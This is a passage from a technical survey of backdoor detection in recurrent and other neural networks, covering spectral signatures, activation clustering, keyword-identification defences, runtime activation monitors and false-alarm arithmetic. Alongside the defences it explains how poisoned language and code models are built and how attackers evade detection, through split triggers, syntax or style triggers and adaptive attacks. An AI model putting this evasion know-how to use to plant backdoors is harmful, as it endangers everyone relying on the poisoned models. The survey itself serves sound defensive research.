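
### Tests on recurrent networks

Few studies have tested either method on recurrent networks. The most informative tests come from software engineering, and none of them uses an LSTM or GRU to sort inputs into a few classes, as a spam filter does.

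Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, applied spectral signatures to a two-layer bidirectional LSTM that suggests a name for a piece of code. The trigger was a line of code that never runs, either the same line every time or a randomly varied one. The attacker wanted the network to output either a fixed name ("create entry") or the correct name with "new" in front.

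They compared two sets of activations: the final hidden and cell states, and the context vectors. A context vector is a weighted mixture of the states from all steps, and there is one for each word of the output. For the context vectors, each sample got the score of its most suspicious one. The table gives the recall.

| Attacker's output, trigger | Share poisoned | Java, final states | Java, context vectors | Python, final states | Python, context vectors |
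|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed name, same line | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 100% | 56.6% |
| Fixed name, varied line | 1% | 3.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 35.7% |
| Fixed name, varied line | 5% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| "New" added, same line | 5% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92.4% |
| "New" added, varied line | 5% | 98.6% | 6.7% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

The final states did better overall, which suggests that an LSTM can carry evidence of a trigger to the end of its input. But they were not reliable. In one Java case they revealed less than half of the poisoned samples while the context vectors revealed almost all of them, and in another the reverse was true. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance which to use. The test also made detection easier by giving the defender the true share of poisoned samples.

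High recall may still not be enough to stop an attack. In another Java test, with 10% of the data poisoned, removing 93.7% of the poisoned samples lowered the attack success rate from 67.9% but still left it at 16.0%.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also tested a network that encodes many separate paths through a program and averages the results. They found at most 32% of the poisoned samples using that average, and sometimes none, but between 34% and 98% using the context vectors. This network averages over paths rather than time steps, but the result shows how averaging can hide a trigger.

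One of their changes to the method was to use the ten directions of greatest variation instead of one. The two-dimensional example shows why this can help. If the eight genuine samples are moved so that four are at (2, −1.5) and four at (−2, 1.5), the main direction becomes (0.8, −0.6). Along it, the genuine samples score 6.25 and the poisoned ones 0, so the method would remove only genuine samples. With two directions and the distance from the average as the score, the poisoned samples get 4 and the genuine ones about 2.7. However, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the best number of directions depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender usually doesn't know.

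The second test is less encouraging. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) describes attacks that teach code autocomplete tools to suggest insecure code, either to everyone or only to chosen developers. One of the tools, Pythia, is an LSTM, and the defender used its last hidden state. The defender even had some of the attacker's poisoned files to help set up the detectors.

| Insecure suggestion, victims | Clustering, recall | Clustering, false positives | Spectral, recall | Spectral, false positives |
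|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption setting, everyone | 100% | 87.5% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| Connection setting, everyone | 100% | 33.6% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| Encryption setting, chosen developers | 100% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 50.1% |
| Connection setting, chosen developers | 99.7% | 44.5% | 100% | 17.8% |

Clustering found nearly all the poisoned files, but it also flagged a third or more of the legitimate ones. For the part of the attack that targeted the encryption setting, spectral signatures flagged a larger share of the legitimate files than of the poisoned ones, which is worse than picking at random. The LSTM had barely learned this part of the attack, since it almost never suggested the insecure setting first after poisoning, so there may have been little to detect. Recurrence is probably not the main problem, because false positive rates for GPT-2, a Transformer, were between 41% and 90%.

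In the third test, *BadCS* (2023) attacked a bidirectional recurrent network used for code search. Spectral signatures found 7% to 23% of the poisoned samples and flagged 13% to 14% of the clean ones. In three of the six settings, it flagged a smaller share of the poisoned samples than of the clean ones. The attacker also changed the training procedure, and neither detection method was designed for that.

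People still use both methods. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) runs them side by side and treats a sample as suspicious if either one flags it. This catches every poisoned sample that either method would catch alone, but it also keeps the false alarms of both.

### When clean and triggered samples mix

Both methods work only if poisoned samples produce different activations from genuine ones, and an attack can prevent this. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested whether spectral signatures could find 100 poisoned images among 800. Although the defender knew the target class and could flag 135 images, the method found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, because their activations overlapped too much with those of genuine images. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested poison without an explicit trigger, and the best F1 score for spectral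 signatures was 0.34, even with 20% of the data poisoned.

Two recent failures of activation clustering involve signals that unfold over time, so they look relevant to recurrent networks. In one, Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, clustered activations from a classifier that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensors. Among the inputs that the classifier assigned to the target class, clean and triggered samples were spread across both clusters. But the classifier was a convolutional network trained only on clean data, and the attackers added their triggers afterwards, so the triggered inputs are closer to adversarial examples as this report uses the term. The network had never learned a separate rule for the trigger, so there was less reason to expect triggered samples to form their own cluster. Chathoth and Lee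 also attacked a model with LSTM layers that identifies people by their walk, but they report no clustering result for it.

The other failure did involve poisoned training. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, tested a convolutional network that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. They clustered clean and triggered test signals and got a silhouette score of about 0.07. They expected a successful detection to score above 0.4. That threshold was high, since no poisoned class in Chen and colleagues' table exceeded 0.33. But a lower threshold would not have helped, because 0.07 is also typical of the clean classes in that table. Salmi and Bogucka don't say that they clustered one class at a time, as the original method does. If they mixed signals from all 11 classes, two clusters would probably have fitted poorly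 with or without a backdoor.

Radio data can also produce the opposite result. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (2023) proposes Activation Clustering as a countermeasure to its own attack, because the poisoned signals resembled target-class signals in raw form but formed a separate cluster in the last hidden layer.

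## Finding trigger words by how far they move the hidden state

Clustering reduces a whole text to one vector, which hides the effect of any single word. A defender can instead measure how much each word changes the hidden state. If the same few words cause unusually large changes in many samples, they may belong to a trigger.

Dai and Chen used this idea in Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI), a defense against their own trigger-sentence attack (*Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*). Like Activation Clustering, BKI needs no trusted data and no knowledge of the trigger or the target class.

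### Two scores for each word

Write $h_{t,j}$ for the value of unit $j$ after word $t$, and $h_{n,j}$ for its value after the last word. Let $h^{(-t)}_{n,j}$ be its final value when the defender deletes word $t$ and runs the network again. The two scores of word $t$ are

$$f_1 = \max_j |h_{t,j} - h_{t-1,j}| \qquad f_2 = \max_j |h_{n,j} - h^{(-t)}_{n,j}|$$

Two scores measure how far a word moves the hidden state. The first is the largest change in any unit when the network reads the word, and the second is the largest change in the final state when the word is missing.

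The one-unit network from earlier shows why the two scores can differ. If the first of ten inputs is 0.05 and the rest are zero, reading the first input moves the state by only 0.05, which is the first score. The state ends at 0.80 but would have stayed at zero without that input, so the second score is 0.80. If the state has instead settled near 0.86 and an input of −1 arrives, followed by ten zeros, the state drops to 0.28, which gives a first score of 0.58. The state then recovers almost completely, so the second score is less than 0.001.

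Both scores use the most affected unit instead of an average over all units. Dai and Chen chose this because earlier research had found that backdoors produce abnormal values in only a few neurons. Yang and colleagues suspected that this was also true of their LSTM agents.

The first score takes only one pass through each text, but the second takes an extra pass for every word. For 25,000 reviews of 200 words each, that is five million extra passes.

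Deleting single words can also understate a trigger's effect. If any four words of a five-word trigger are enough to activate the backdoor, deleting one hardly changes the final state. Dai and Chen found that sometimes several trigger words have nearly equal scores and none is decisive, and that occasionally an unusual word elsewhere in the text scores higher than all of them. BKI therefore keeps the five highest-scoring words of each sample.

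### From word scores to one keyword

These words go into a table with one row for each combination of word and label. Each row records how many samples with that label the word was listed for (num) and its average score in those samples. The table separates labels because all poisoned samples carry the target label. If "late" is listed for 500 poisoned reviews labelled positive, its high scores there aren't averaged with its scores in negative reviews.

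BKI then ranks the rows by

$$g = \text{average score} \times \log_{10}(\text{num}) \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{s}{\text{num}}\right)$$

where $s$ is a constant that determines which counts the formula favours. Suppose there are 25,000 training samples and $s$ is 2,500², or 6.25 million. The two logarithms then multiply to the following frequency factors.

| Samples that list the word | First logarithm | Second logarithm | Frequency factor |
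|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 5.80 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 9.6 |
| 500 | 2.70 | 4.10 | 11.1 |
| 2,500 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 11.5 |
| 12,500 | 4.10 | 2.70 | 11.1 |

The two logarithms add up to $\log_{10} s$, so their product is largest when they are equal, at 2,500 samples. A word listed for only one sample gets 0 however high its score, which eliminates outliers such as an unusual name. Between 500 and 12,500 samples the factor varies by only about 4%, so the average score largely determines how candidates in that range rank. For example, a trigger word with an average score of 0.8 in 500 poisoned reviews gets 8.8, while "wonderful", with an average of 0.6 in 2,500 reviews, gets 6.9.

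An earlier version of the method used only the deletion score and left out the last logarithm, which favored very common words. A word listed for 12,500 samples could outrank a word listed for 500 with only about two-thirds of its average score.

BKI takes the word with the highest $g$ as the keyword and removes the samples whose lists include it. The defender then trains a new network on the rest. One word is enough to identify the poisoned samples if they all contain the same trigger sentence.

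### Results on 24 poisoned networks

Dai and Chen poisoned four datasets with six trigger sentences each, including "time flies like an arrow" and "it includes the following aspects". This gave 24 poisoned bidirectional LSTMs, with poisoning rates of 2% to 4%. In every case, the keyword BKI chose was part of the trigger. The table gives the lowest and highest result for each dataset.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Attack success after retraining |
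|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.4–99.6% | 98.0–100% | 9.7–14.7% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 98.9–100% | 97.5–100% | 0–2.1% |
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) | 99.6–100% | 91.8–99.8% | 1.0–2.5% |
| News articles (Reuters) | 99.2–100% | 95.0–100% | 0.3–11.7% |

For comparison, the attacks in an earlier round of 12 networks succeeded on 94.3% to 99.9% of triggered texts before the defence. After it, they succeeded on 12.6% to 22.7% of film reviews and at most 1.0% of encyclopedia entries.

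The remaining attack success on film reviews is probably mostly ordinary error, since a clean network got 13.3% of film reviews wrong. The 11.7% on Reuters, from the trigger "bind the sack before it be full", is harder to explain. BKI had found 96.5% of the poisoned articles, and no other trigger there exceeded 4.9%. The backdoor may have partly survived, or the network may simply confuse two news topics.

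Precision was lowest, at 90.4%, for "it's never too late to mend" in film reviews, where BKI chose "late" as the keyword. With 500 poisoned reviews in the data, this means BKI also removed about 53 genuine ones. In the earlier round, BKI chose the rarer word "mend" for the same sentence, and precision was 100%. Recall was lowest for "it includes the following aspects" in newsgroup posts, where BKI missed about one poisoned post in twelve, but the attack success rate still fell to 1.8%.

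Dai and Chen also tried a variant that scores pairs of neighbouring words. Pairs such as "late to" are rarer in genuine text than "late" alone, and the lowest precision rose from 90.4% to 98.6%. But the lowest recall fell to 82.6%, and some backdoors remained more effective. On the encyclopedia entries, the pair "it caught" identified 91.4% of the poisoned samples, which left about 24 of 280 in the training set. The attack then succeeded 14.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% when BKI used "caught" alone. Losing a few dozen genuine samples is usually less of a problem for a defender than leaving in a few dozen poisoned ones, so the single-word version seems the better default.

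### What happens without a backdoor

BKI always returns a keyword, even when the dataset is clean, just as k-means always returns two groups. A defender who uses it as a precaution will therefore lose some genuine data. Dai and Chen measured this loss on clean versions of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Removed, single words | Accuracy after | Removed, word pairs | Accuracy after |
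|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.7% | 0.9% | 85.9% | 0.7% | 85.7% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 96.7% | 6.9% | 95.7% | 3.4% | 97.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | 81.6% | 2.5% | 78.6% | 0.6% | 80.4% |
| News articles | 90.9% | 2.0% | 90.7% | 1.1% | 90.6% |

The three-point fall on newsgroup posts may be mostly chance. The six networks that Dai and Chen retrained after removing poison from that dataset ranged from 77.8% to 81.8%.

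The 6.9% loss on encyclopedia entries is nearly the size of a whole class, since the entries are divided into 14 equal classes of about 7.1% each. Perhaps BKI chose a word such as "village" that appears in almost every entry of one class and legitimately determines the label. The formula cannot distinguish such a word from a trigger. A person reading the removed samples would probably notice the difference at once, because these samples would be correctly labeled, unlike poisoned ones.

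### Later tests on LSTMs

BKI did much worse in an independent test. In *ONION*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. They compared BKI with their own defence, also called ONION, which uses a language model to find words that make a sentence less fluent and deletes them before the classifier reads it. ONION does not use the classifier's hidden states. The table gives the attack success rates.

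| Trigger | No defence | With BKI | With ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 94.1% | 74.6% | 47.8% |
| Words of medium frequency | 96.5% | 84.8% | 28.0% |
| Common words | 58.3% | 49.4% | 45.9% |
| A fixed sentence | 99.5% | 86.5% | 77.2% |

Part of the explanation may be that the word attacks used several different triggers. In the paper's examples, each poisoned sentence contains one of "mn", "mb" and "tq". BKI removes only the samples that share a single keyword, so most of the poisoned samples would stay in the training set. The use of several triggers can't explain the result for the fixed sentence, which is the kind of trigger BKI was built for. The texts are also much shorter than full reviews, averaging under 20 words, so one of the original words can move the final state a long way and may score as high as the trigger or higher. Qi, Chen and colleagues do not report how many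 poisoned samples BKI found, a figure that would help to settle the question.

In a later benchmark, *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) ran BKI on the same dataset with BERT instead of an LSTM. It reduced the success rate of a sentence trigger from 100% to 33.6%. When Qi, Chen and colleagues tested BKI with BERT, a sentence trigger still succeeded 86.5% of the time. The results differ by more than 50 percentage points even though both tests used the same method, dataset and type of network, so the details of the attack or the implementation must matter a great deal. Those details may also partly explain the poor result on the LSTM.

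Fan, Si and colleagues (2021) use a different method to look for poisoned samples in recurrent classifiers. In *Text backdoor detection using an interpretable RNN abstract model*, they convert the network into a finite automaton, a simplified machine with a limited number of states, similar to the maps of abstract states described earlier. They find trigger words by comparing the automaton's behavior on backdoored and normal sentences, and report effective detection on four datasets.

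Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Textual Backdoor Defense via Poisoned Sample Recognition*, use the network's outputs instead of its hidden states. They first train a network with noise added to the word embeddings, so that it learns the task but little or nothing of the backdoor. They flag training samples whose labels differ from this network's predictions. They then add each flagged sample to the start of several normal texts and classify the combined texts with a second network, which has learned the backdoor. If the sample contains a trigger, the predicted class of the normal texts changes.

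On a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST-2, this reduced the success rate of a sentence trigger from 100% to 8.6%, and on full film reviews from 91.0% to 0.8%. The success rate of a word trigger on SST-2 fell from 94.0% to zero. Even a clean LSTM misclassifies some SST-2 sentences, so to get a rate of zero, Shao and colleagues probably counted only texts that a clean network classifies correctly. Their rates are therefore not directly comparable with those for BKI, but they suggest that a defender can find poisoned samples for an LSTM without scoring individual words.

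### Attacks that leave no single keyword

BKI assumes that the attacker has planted only one backdoor. If there are two with unrelated trigger sentences, BKI picks a keyword from one of them and leaves the other's poisoned samples in the training data. The defender could run BKI again on the remaining data, but it always returns a keyword, so the defender can't tell from the method when to stop.

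BKI also works only if the same trigger words recur across the poisoned samples. If an attacker divides 500 poisoned samples among 50 trigger sentences that share no words, each trigger word appears in about 10 samples, and its frequency factor falls from 11.1 to 5.8. A trigger word could still rank first if its average score were high enough, but BKI would then remove about 10 poisoned samples and leave 490. This attack is harder to carry out because the network has to learn either 50 separate triggers from 10 samples each or some feature that the triggers share.

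Sentence structure can serve as such a shared feature. For instance, an attacker might rewrite every poisoned review so that it opens with a subordinate clause. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi et al. (2021) used sentence structure as the trigger without inserting any fixed word or sentence, and the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time. Other attackers use writing style in the same way.

Cui and colleagues tested BKI against both kinds of trigger, and it gave no protection. The attack success rate rose from 86.1% to 88.5% for sentence structure and from 77.3% to 81.6% for style. Removing every poisoned sample would have lowered these rates to 32.5% and 29.0%. They would not reach zero because the rewriting alone causes some misclassifications. The network was BERT, but an LSTM would probably give the same result, because deleting one word leaves most of the structure in place and a word such as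 "when" is common in genuine reviews of either class.

The hidden states did contain evidence of these attacks. When Cui and colleagues clustered the final states and kept only the largest cluster for each label, attack success fell to 45.6% for sentence-structure triggers and 22.4% for style triggers.

Like other methods that clean the training data, BKI can't help a user who receives a network that is already trained, which Qi, Chen and colleagues consider the more common situation.

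## Checking activations against clean data while the network is in use

A user who receives a finished network can still check each input as it is processed, by measuring how far the network's activations depart from those recorded on clean data. The user can count units with abnormal values, calculate a distance from the clean activations, or follow the input from layer to layer. The tests described below all used feed-forward networks, so the value of these methods for an LSTM is mostly inferred.

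### Counting units outside their normal range

The simplest monitor works as follows:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the value of every monitored unit.
2. Store a lower and an upper limit for each unit, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its values.
3. For each new input, count the units whose values fall outside their limits.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

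With these percentiles, each unit is outside its limits on 4% of clean inputs. In a layer of 256 units, about 10 will be outside their limits on an average clean input, and the threshold has to allow for this.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a variant with separate limits for each class. It monitors only the units whose values are always positive or always negative for a given class. If one of these units changes sign, the monitor counts the change even if the new value would be ordinary in another class.

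*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested a range monitor on a backdoored agent. The agent had to cross a small grid with a river of lava to reach a goal. Every layout also contained a row of three extra lava squares, and the trigger was a layout in which this row and the river formed a cross. When the cross appeared, the agent walked into the lava.

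This trigger is hard to filter out because it contains only ordinary lava squares. An earlier defence that removes unfamiliar elements from what the agent sees had failed against a similar trigger, a single missing tile in the game Breakout.

The researchers trained a clean agent and a backdoored one, and both were about 95% accurate in 1,000 trials without the trigger. They set the limits using 10,000 clean episodes, so the monitor needed no examples of the trigger. They tried nine pairs of percentiles and 80 thresholds. The best monitor used the 2nd and 98th percentiles. It flagged 92% of episodes with the trigger and 3% of those without it, for an F1 score of 0.94. The paper gives the best AUROC as 96% in one place and 98% in another. It is also inconsistent about whether the monitor used 64 units or all 256.

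These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they are the best of 720 combinations. It is also unclear whether the monitor detects the backdoor or just the unusual layout. Showing the same crosses to the clean agent would help answer this, but Vyas and colleagues don't report such a test.

The agent's network was convolutional, and the paper describes no recurrent part. The monitor gave one verdict per episode, and the researchers left the study of patterns over time to future work.

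### Distance and density

A range monitor checks each unit separately, so it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two units each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean inputs, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The pair (1, 1) is then ordinary and (1, −1) is very unusual, but a range monitor would accept both.

The Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use it in four steps:

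1. Record a layer's activation vector $f(x)$ for every clean training input.
2. Calculate the average vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which describes how the units vary together around these averages.
3. For a new input, calculate the squared distance to each class,

$$D_c(x) = (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

4. Raise an alarm if even the smallest of these distances exceeds a threshold.

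In the example, the squared distance is 1.05 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1), although both points are the same ordinary distance from the average.

Lee and colleagues also refined the method by shifting each input slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, which tends to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They then combined the distances from several layers, using weights learned from examples. The table shows how well a classifier of small photographs could detect images of house numbers, which were unlike anything in its training data.

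| Method | Unfamiliar images caught at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN, an earlier method | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis, nudged inputs | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, both refinements | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The network's confidence distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of almost 90%, but at a false positive rate of 5% it detects only a third of the unfamiliar ones.

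The method also detected adversarial photographs. At the same false positive rate, it caught 95.8% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. The best earlier method caught 82.9%. A detector tuned only on FGSM examples also worked on more complex attacks, which is useful because defenders rarely have samples of the attack they will face.

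The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single cloud of points. If a class consists of several separate clusters, its average may lie in an empty region, and an input there would wrongly look normal. Kernel density estimation avoids this by comparing the input with the individual clean samples. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, apply it to the last hidden layer. If the network assigns the input to class $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of clean training samples in that class, the density, here averaged over the class, is

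$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x) - f(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A sample at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at 3σ adds only about 0.0001. A low density means few clean samples of the predicted class are nearby. If σ is too small, clean inputs also fall into gaps between the samples. If σ is too large, the estimate blurs the difference between crowded and empty regions.

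Density works poorly when an attack ends close to the clean samples of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the variation in the network's outputs over 50 runs with randomly chosen units switched off. In their test with BIM on small photographs, the two measures complemented each other. When the attack stopped as soon as the class flipped, the variation increased for 83.4% of images and the density fell for 76.4%. When the attack continued well past the boundary, the variation increased for only 4.0% of images, but the density fell for 98.8%.

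A detector that combined both measures had an AUROC of 92.6% on handwritten digits, 90.2% on house numbers and 85.5% on photographs. Its weakest result was 72.2%, for FGSM on photographs. The harmless images in these tests included some with random noise, which made the task harder but more realistic. All the networks were convolutional, and Feinman and colleagues named recurrent networks as future work.

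### Following an input from layer to layer

An attacked image produces activations like those of its original class in the first layers of a network, but the network ends up assigning it to another class. A detector can look for this change across layers.

Carrara, Falchi and colleagues record an input's distance from reference points for each class at every layer. Adversarial images, unlike authentic ones, tended to deviate from these points, but the attackers in the test didn't know about the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019) describes a related method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. At each layer, it finds the training samples closest to the input and counts how many have labels other than the class under consideration. It then uses a separate set of clean inputs to judge whether the total is unusual.

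A third method follows the predicted class. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (later retitled *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*), describe it as follows:

1. For each layer, build a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts the class from that layer's activations alone.
2. On clean data, measure the probability $p_l$ that the predicted class changes between layer $l-1$ and layer $l$.
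3. For a new input, multiply together $p_l$ for every layer where the class changes and $1 - p_l$ for every layer where it stays the same.
4. Raise an alarm if the logarithm of the product is below a threshold.

Suppose clean inputs change class at four successive layers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. The probability that a clean input changes class only at the first layer is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.25. The probability that it changes only at the last is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.012, so a late change is far more suspicious than an early one.

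At each layer, Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) ranks a set of clean samples by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A genuine speed-limit sign might have the ranks 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 over five layers. A stop sign with a trigger that makes the network classify it as a speed-limit sign might have 40, 35, 12, 2, 1, because in the early layers the nearest samples are mostly other stop signs. A detector trained on the rank sequences of clean samples flags inputs with unusual sequences.

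TED has trouble with attacks designed to make triggered inputs produce activations similar to clean ones. It compares every input with clean samples from all classes together, so a sequence can pass because it would be normal for some other class. To address these attacks, *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate detector for each predicted class. It also gives more weight to layers in which that class is clearly separate from the others.

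They tested both versions on image classifiers with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images. They gave TED-LaST 200 clean samples per class and set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for two of these disguised attacks, along with the best score among three other detectors.

| Images, attack | Best of three others | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
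| Photographs, Adap-Blend | 64.6% | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, Adap-Patch | 2.5% | 79.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Blend | 11.8% | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Patch | 50.8% | 60.1% | 98.0% |

The precision and F1 scores in the first row imply that TED caught about 57% of the triggered photographs and TED-LaST about 93%. Mo and colleagues also tried harder attacks, including some in which one trigger could produce several target classes. TED-LaST's lowest F1 score was 85.6%, on an attack where TED scored 58.7%. Using a separate detector for each class seems to be important, because adding clean samples from even one unrelated class noticeably lowered the AUROC. All these kinds of detectors generally become less reliable against attackers who know how the detectors work.

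### Time steps in place of layers

A recurrent network usually has few layers but many time steps, so a defender could apply these methods to the state after each word instead of the activations of each layer. For a film review, the defender could predict a class after every word and look for unlikely changes, or rank clean reviews at each step by how close their states are to the state of the review being checked.

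The studies above did not test this. *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (2022) mentions earlier work in which an LSTM accurately distinguished adversarial images from authentic ones, but that LSTM was the detector, and it processed another network's layers as if they were time steps. Yang and colleagues proposed a monitor for their LSTM agent but did not build it. The closest test is DeepStellar's comparison of traces, which uses actual time steps.

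The analogy between layers and steps is imperfect. Every layer of a feed-forward network processes the same complete input, so a late change of class is suspicious. But a recurrent network receives a new word at every step, which may be a good reason to change class. For example, if a clean review begins "A brilliant first hour" and continues "but the rest is a mess", the network should change its classification from positive to negative. A monitor would have to learn how often this happens in clean reviews, which probably depends on their length and style.

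In the one-unit network described earlier, clean states range from about −0.86 to 0.86, so a monitor with one range for all inputs would accept every state of the tampered sequence. Separate limits for each predicted class and step could detect the tampering, but they would also flag untampered borderline inputs.

Counting the units outside their range may also be the wrong approach for an LSTM. With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, about five of 128 units will be outside their range at any step by chance. If the LSTM stores the trigger as a lasting shift in a single unit, the count rises only from about five to six, which is hard to notice. Measuring how long each unit stays outside its range would probably be better, although units that change slowly can also stay outside for many steps in a clean LSTM.

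### Whether one detector can catch both attacks

Jin and colleagues tested whether four detectors designed for adversarial examples could also detect backdoor triggers. They used classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. The trigger was a white square on the digits and signs, and either a square or a pattern spread over the whole image on the faces. All the backdoors had attack success rates close to 100%. The adversarial examples came from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

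Two of the detectors were label switching and kernel density, as described above. A third estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality, which compares the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean samples of the predicted class:

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

An input inside a cloud of samples has some neighbours that are much closer than others. For example, neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated local intrinsic dimensionality of 1.4. If the input is outside the cloud, its neighbours are all about equally far away. Distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give an estimate of about 19, so a high value is suspicious.

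The fourth detector uses altered copies of the network rather than activations. It makes 100 copies by adding random noise to some of the weights, then counts how many assign the input a different class than the original network does.

Adversarial and triggered images have much in common inside the network. In the first layers, both closely resembled their original class, and in deeper layers they moved to the wrong one. In most of the tests, both also lay farther from the clean samples of the predicted class than genuine members of that class do. Label switching barely distinguished the two attacks.

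Adversarial images usually stop just past the boundary between classes, while a trigger, which has to work on every image, pushes most of them much farther. With a little noise in the weights, adversarial images changed class far more often than clean or triggered ones. With a lot of noise, most clean images changed class too, while most triggered images kept theirs. To catch both attacks this way, a defender needs one rule for images that change class too easily and another for images that hardly ever change.

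The table gives the AUROC for each detector.

| Images and trigger | Attack | Altered copies | Label switching | Density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | Adversarial | 97.6% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Digits, square | Backdoor | 92.7% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96.7% |
| Traffic signs, square | Adversarial | 93.9% | 85.0% | 79.5% | 90.7% |
| Traffic signs, square | Backdoor | 81.8% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
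| Faces, square | Adversarial | 92.5% | 94.5% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Faces, square | Backdoor | 96.5% | 94.9% | 99.6% | 87.7% |
| Faces, spread pattern | Adversarial | 84.9% | 94.5% | 78.0% | 85.1% |
| Faces, spread pattern | Backdoor | 80.8% | 95.7% | 70.9% | 75.9% |

In 10 of the 16 comparisons, the backdoor was easier to detect than the adversarial attack, even though the detectors were built to detect adversarial attacks. The density detector was almost perfect on the square triggers but did poorly on the spread pattern. Label switching was the most consistent detector, scoring about 85% or more in every row.

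Other defences worked against only one of the attacks. Reducing an image's colours or smoothing it often removes an adversarial change but usually leaves a trigger intact. Switching off random units detected triggered images in the larger networks but failed on the small digit classifier.

One activation score can detect both adversarial examples and backdoor attacks, at least in image classifiers. It is less clear how well a single threshold would work for both, because Jin and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each attack and chose the detectors' settings separately for each task. A defender would still want to know which attack has occurred, because rejecting the input is enough to stop an adversarial example, while a backdoor is a reason to stop using the network.

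Speed could be another problem. The digit classifier took 1.5 milliseconds per image, while the checks took 2.7 milliseconds for density, 5.7 for label switching and 230 for the altered copies. On faces, classification took under 8 milliseconds, the density check about 40 and the local dimensionality check about 200. If a density check took 2.7 milliseconds at every step of an LSTM, checking a 71-word review would take almost 0.2 seconds.

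Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes a formal notion of undetectable backdoors, under which no efficient test can tell a backdoored network from a clean one.

### A hundred attacks in a million inputs

Attacks may be much rarer than the one in a hundred assumed in the first section's example. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 3%. The detector flags 97 of the attacks and 3% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which is 29,997 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 310 is real. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 500 hours to check them all.

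The table shows how this changes with the false positive rate, on the generous assumption that recall stays at 97%.

| False positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 97 | 0.2% |
| 3% | 29,997 | 97 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 97 | 8.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 97 | 49% |

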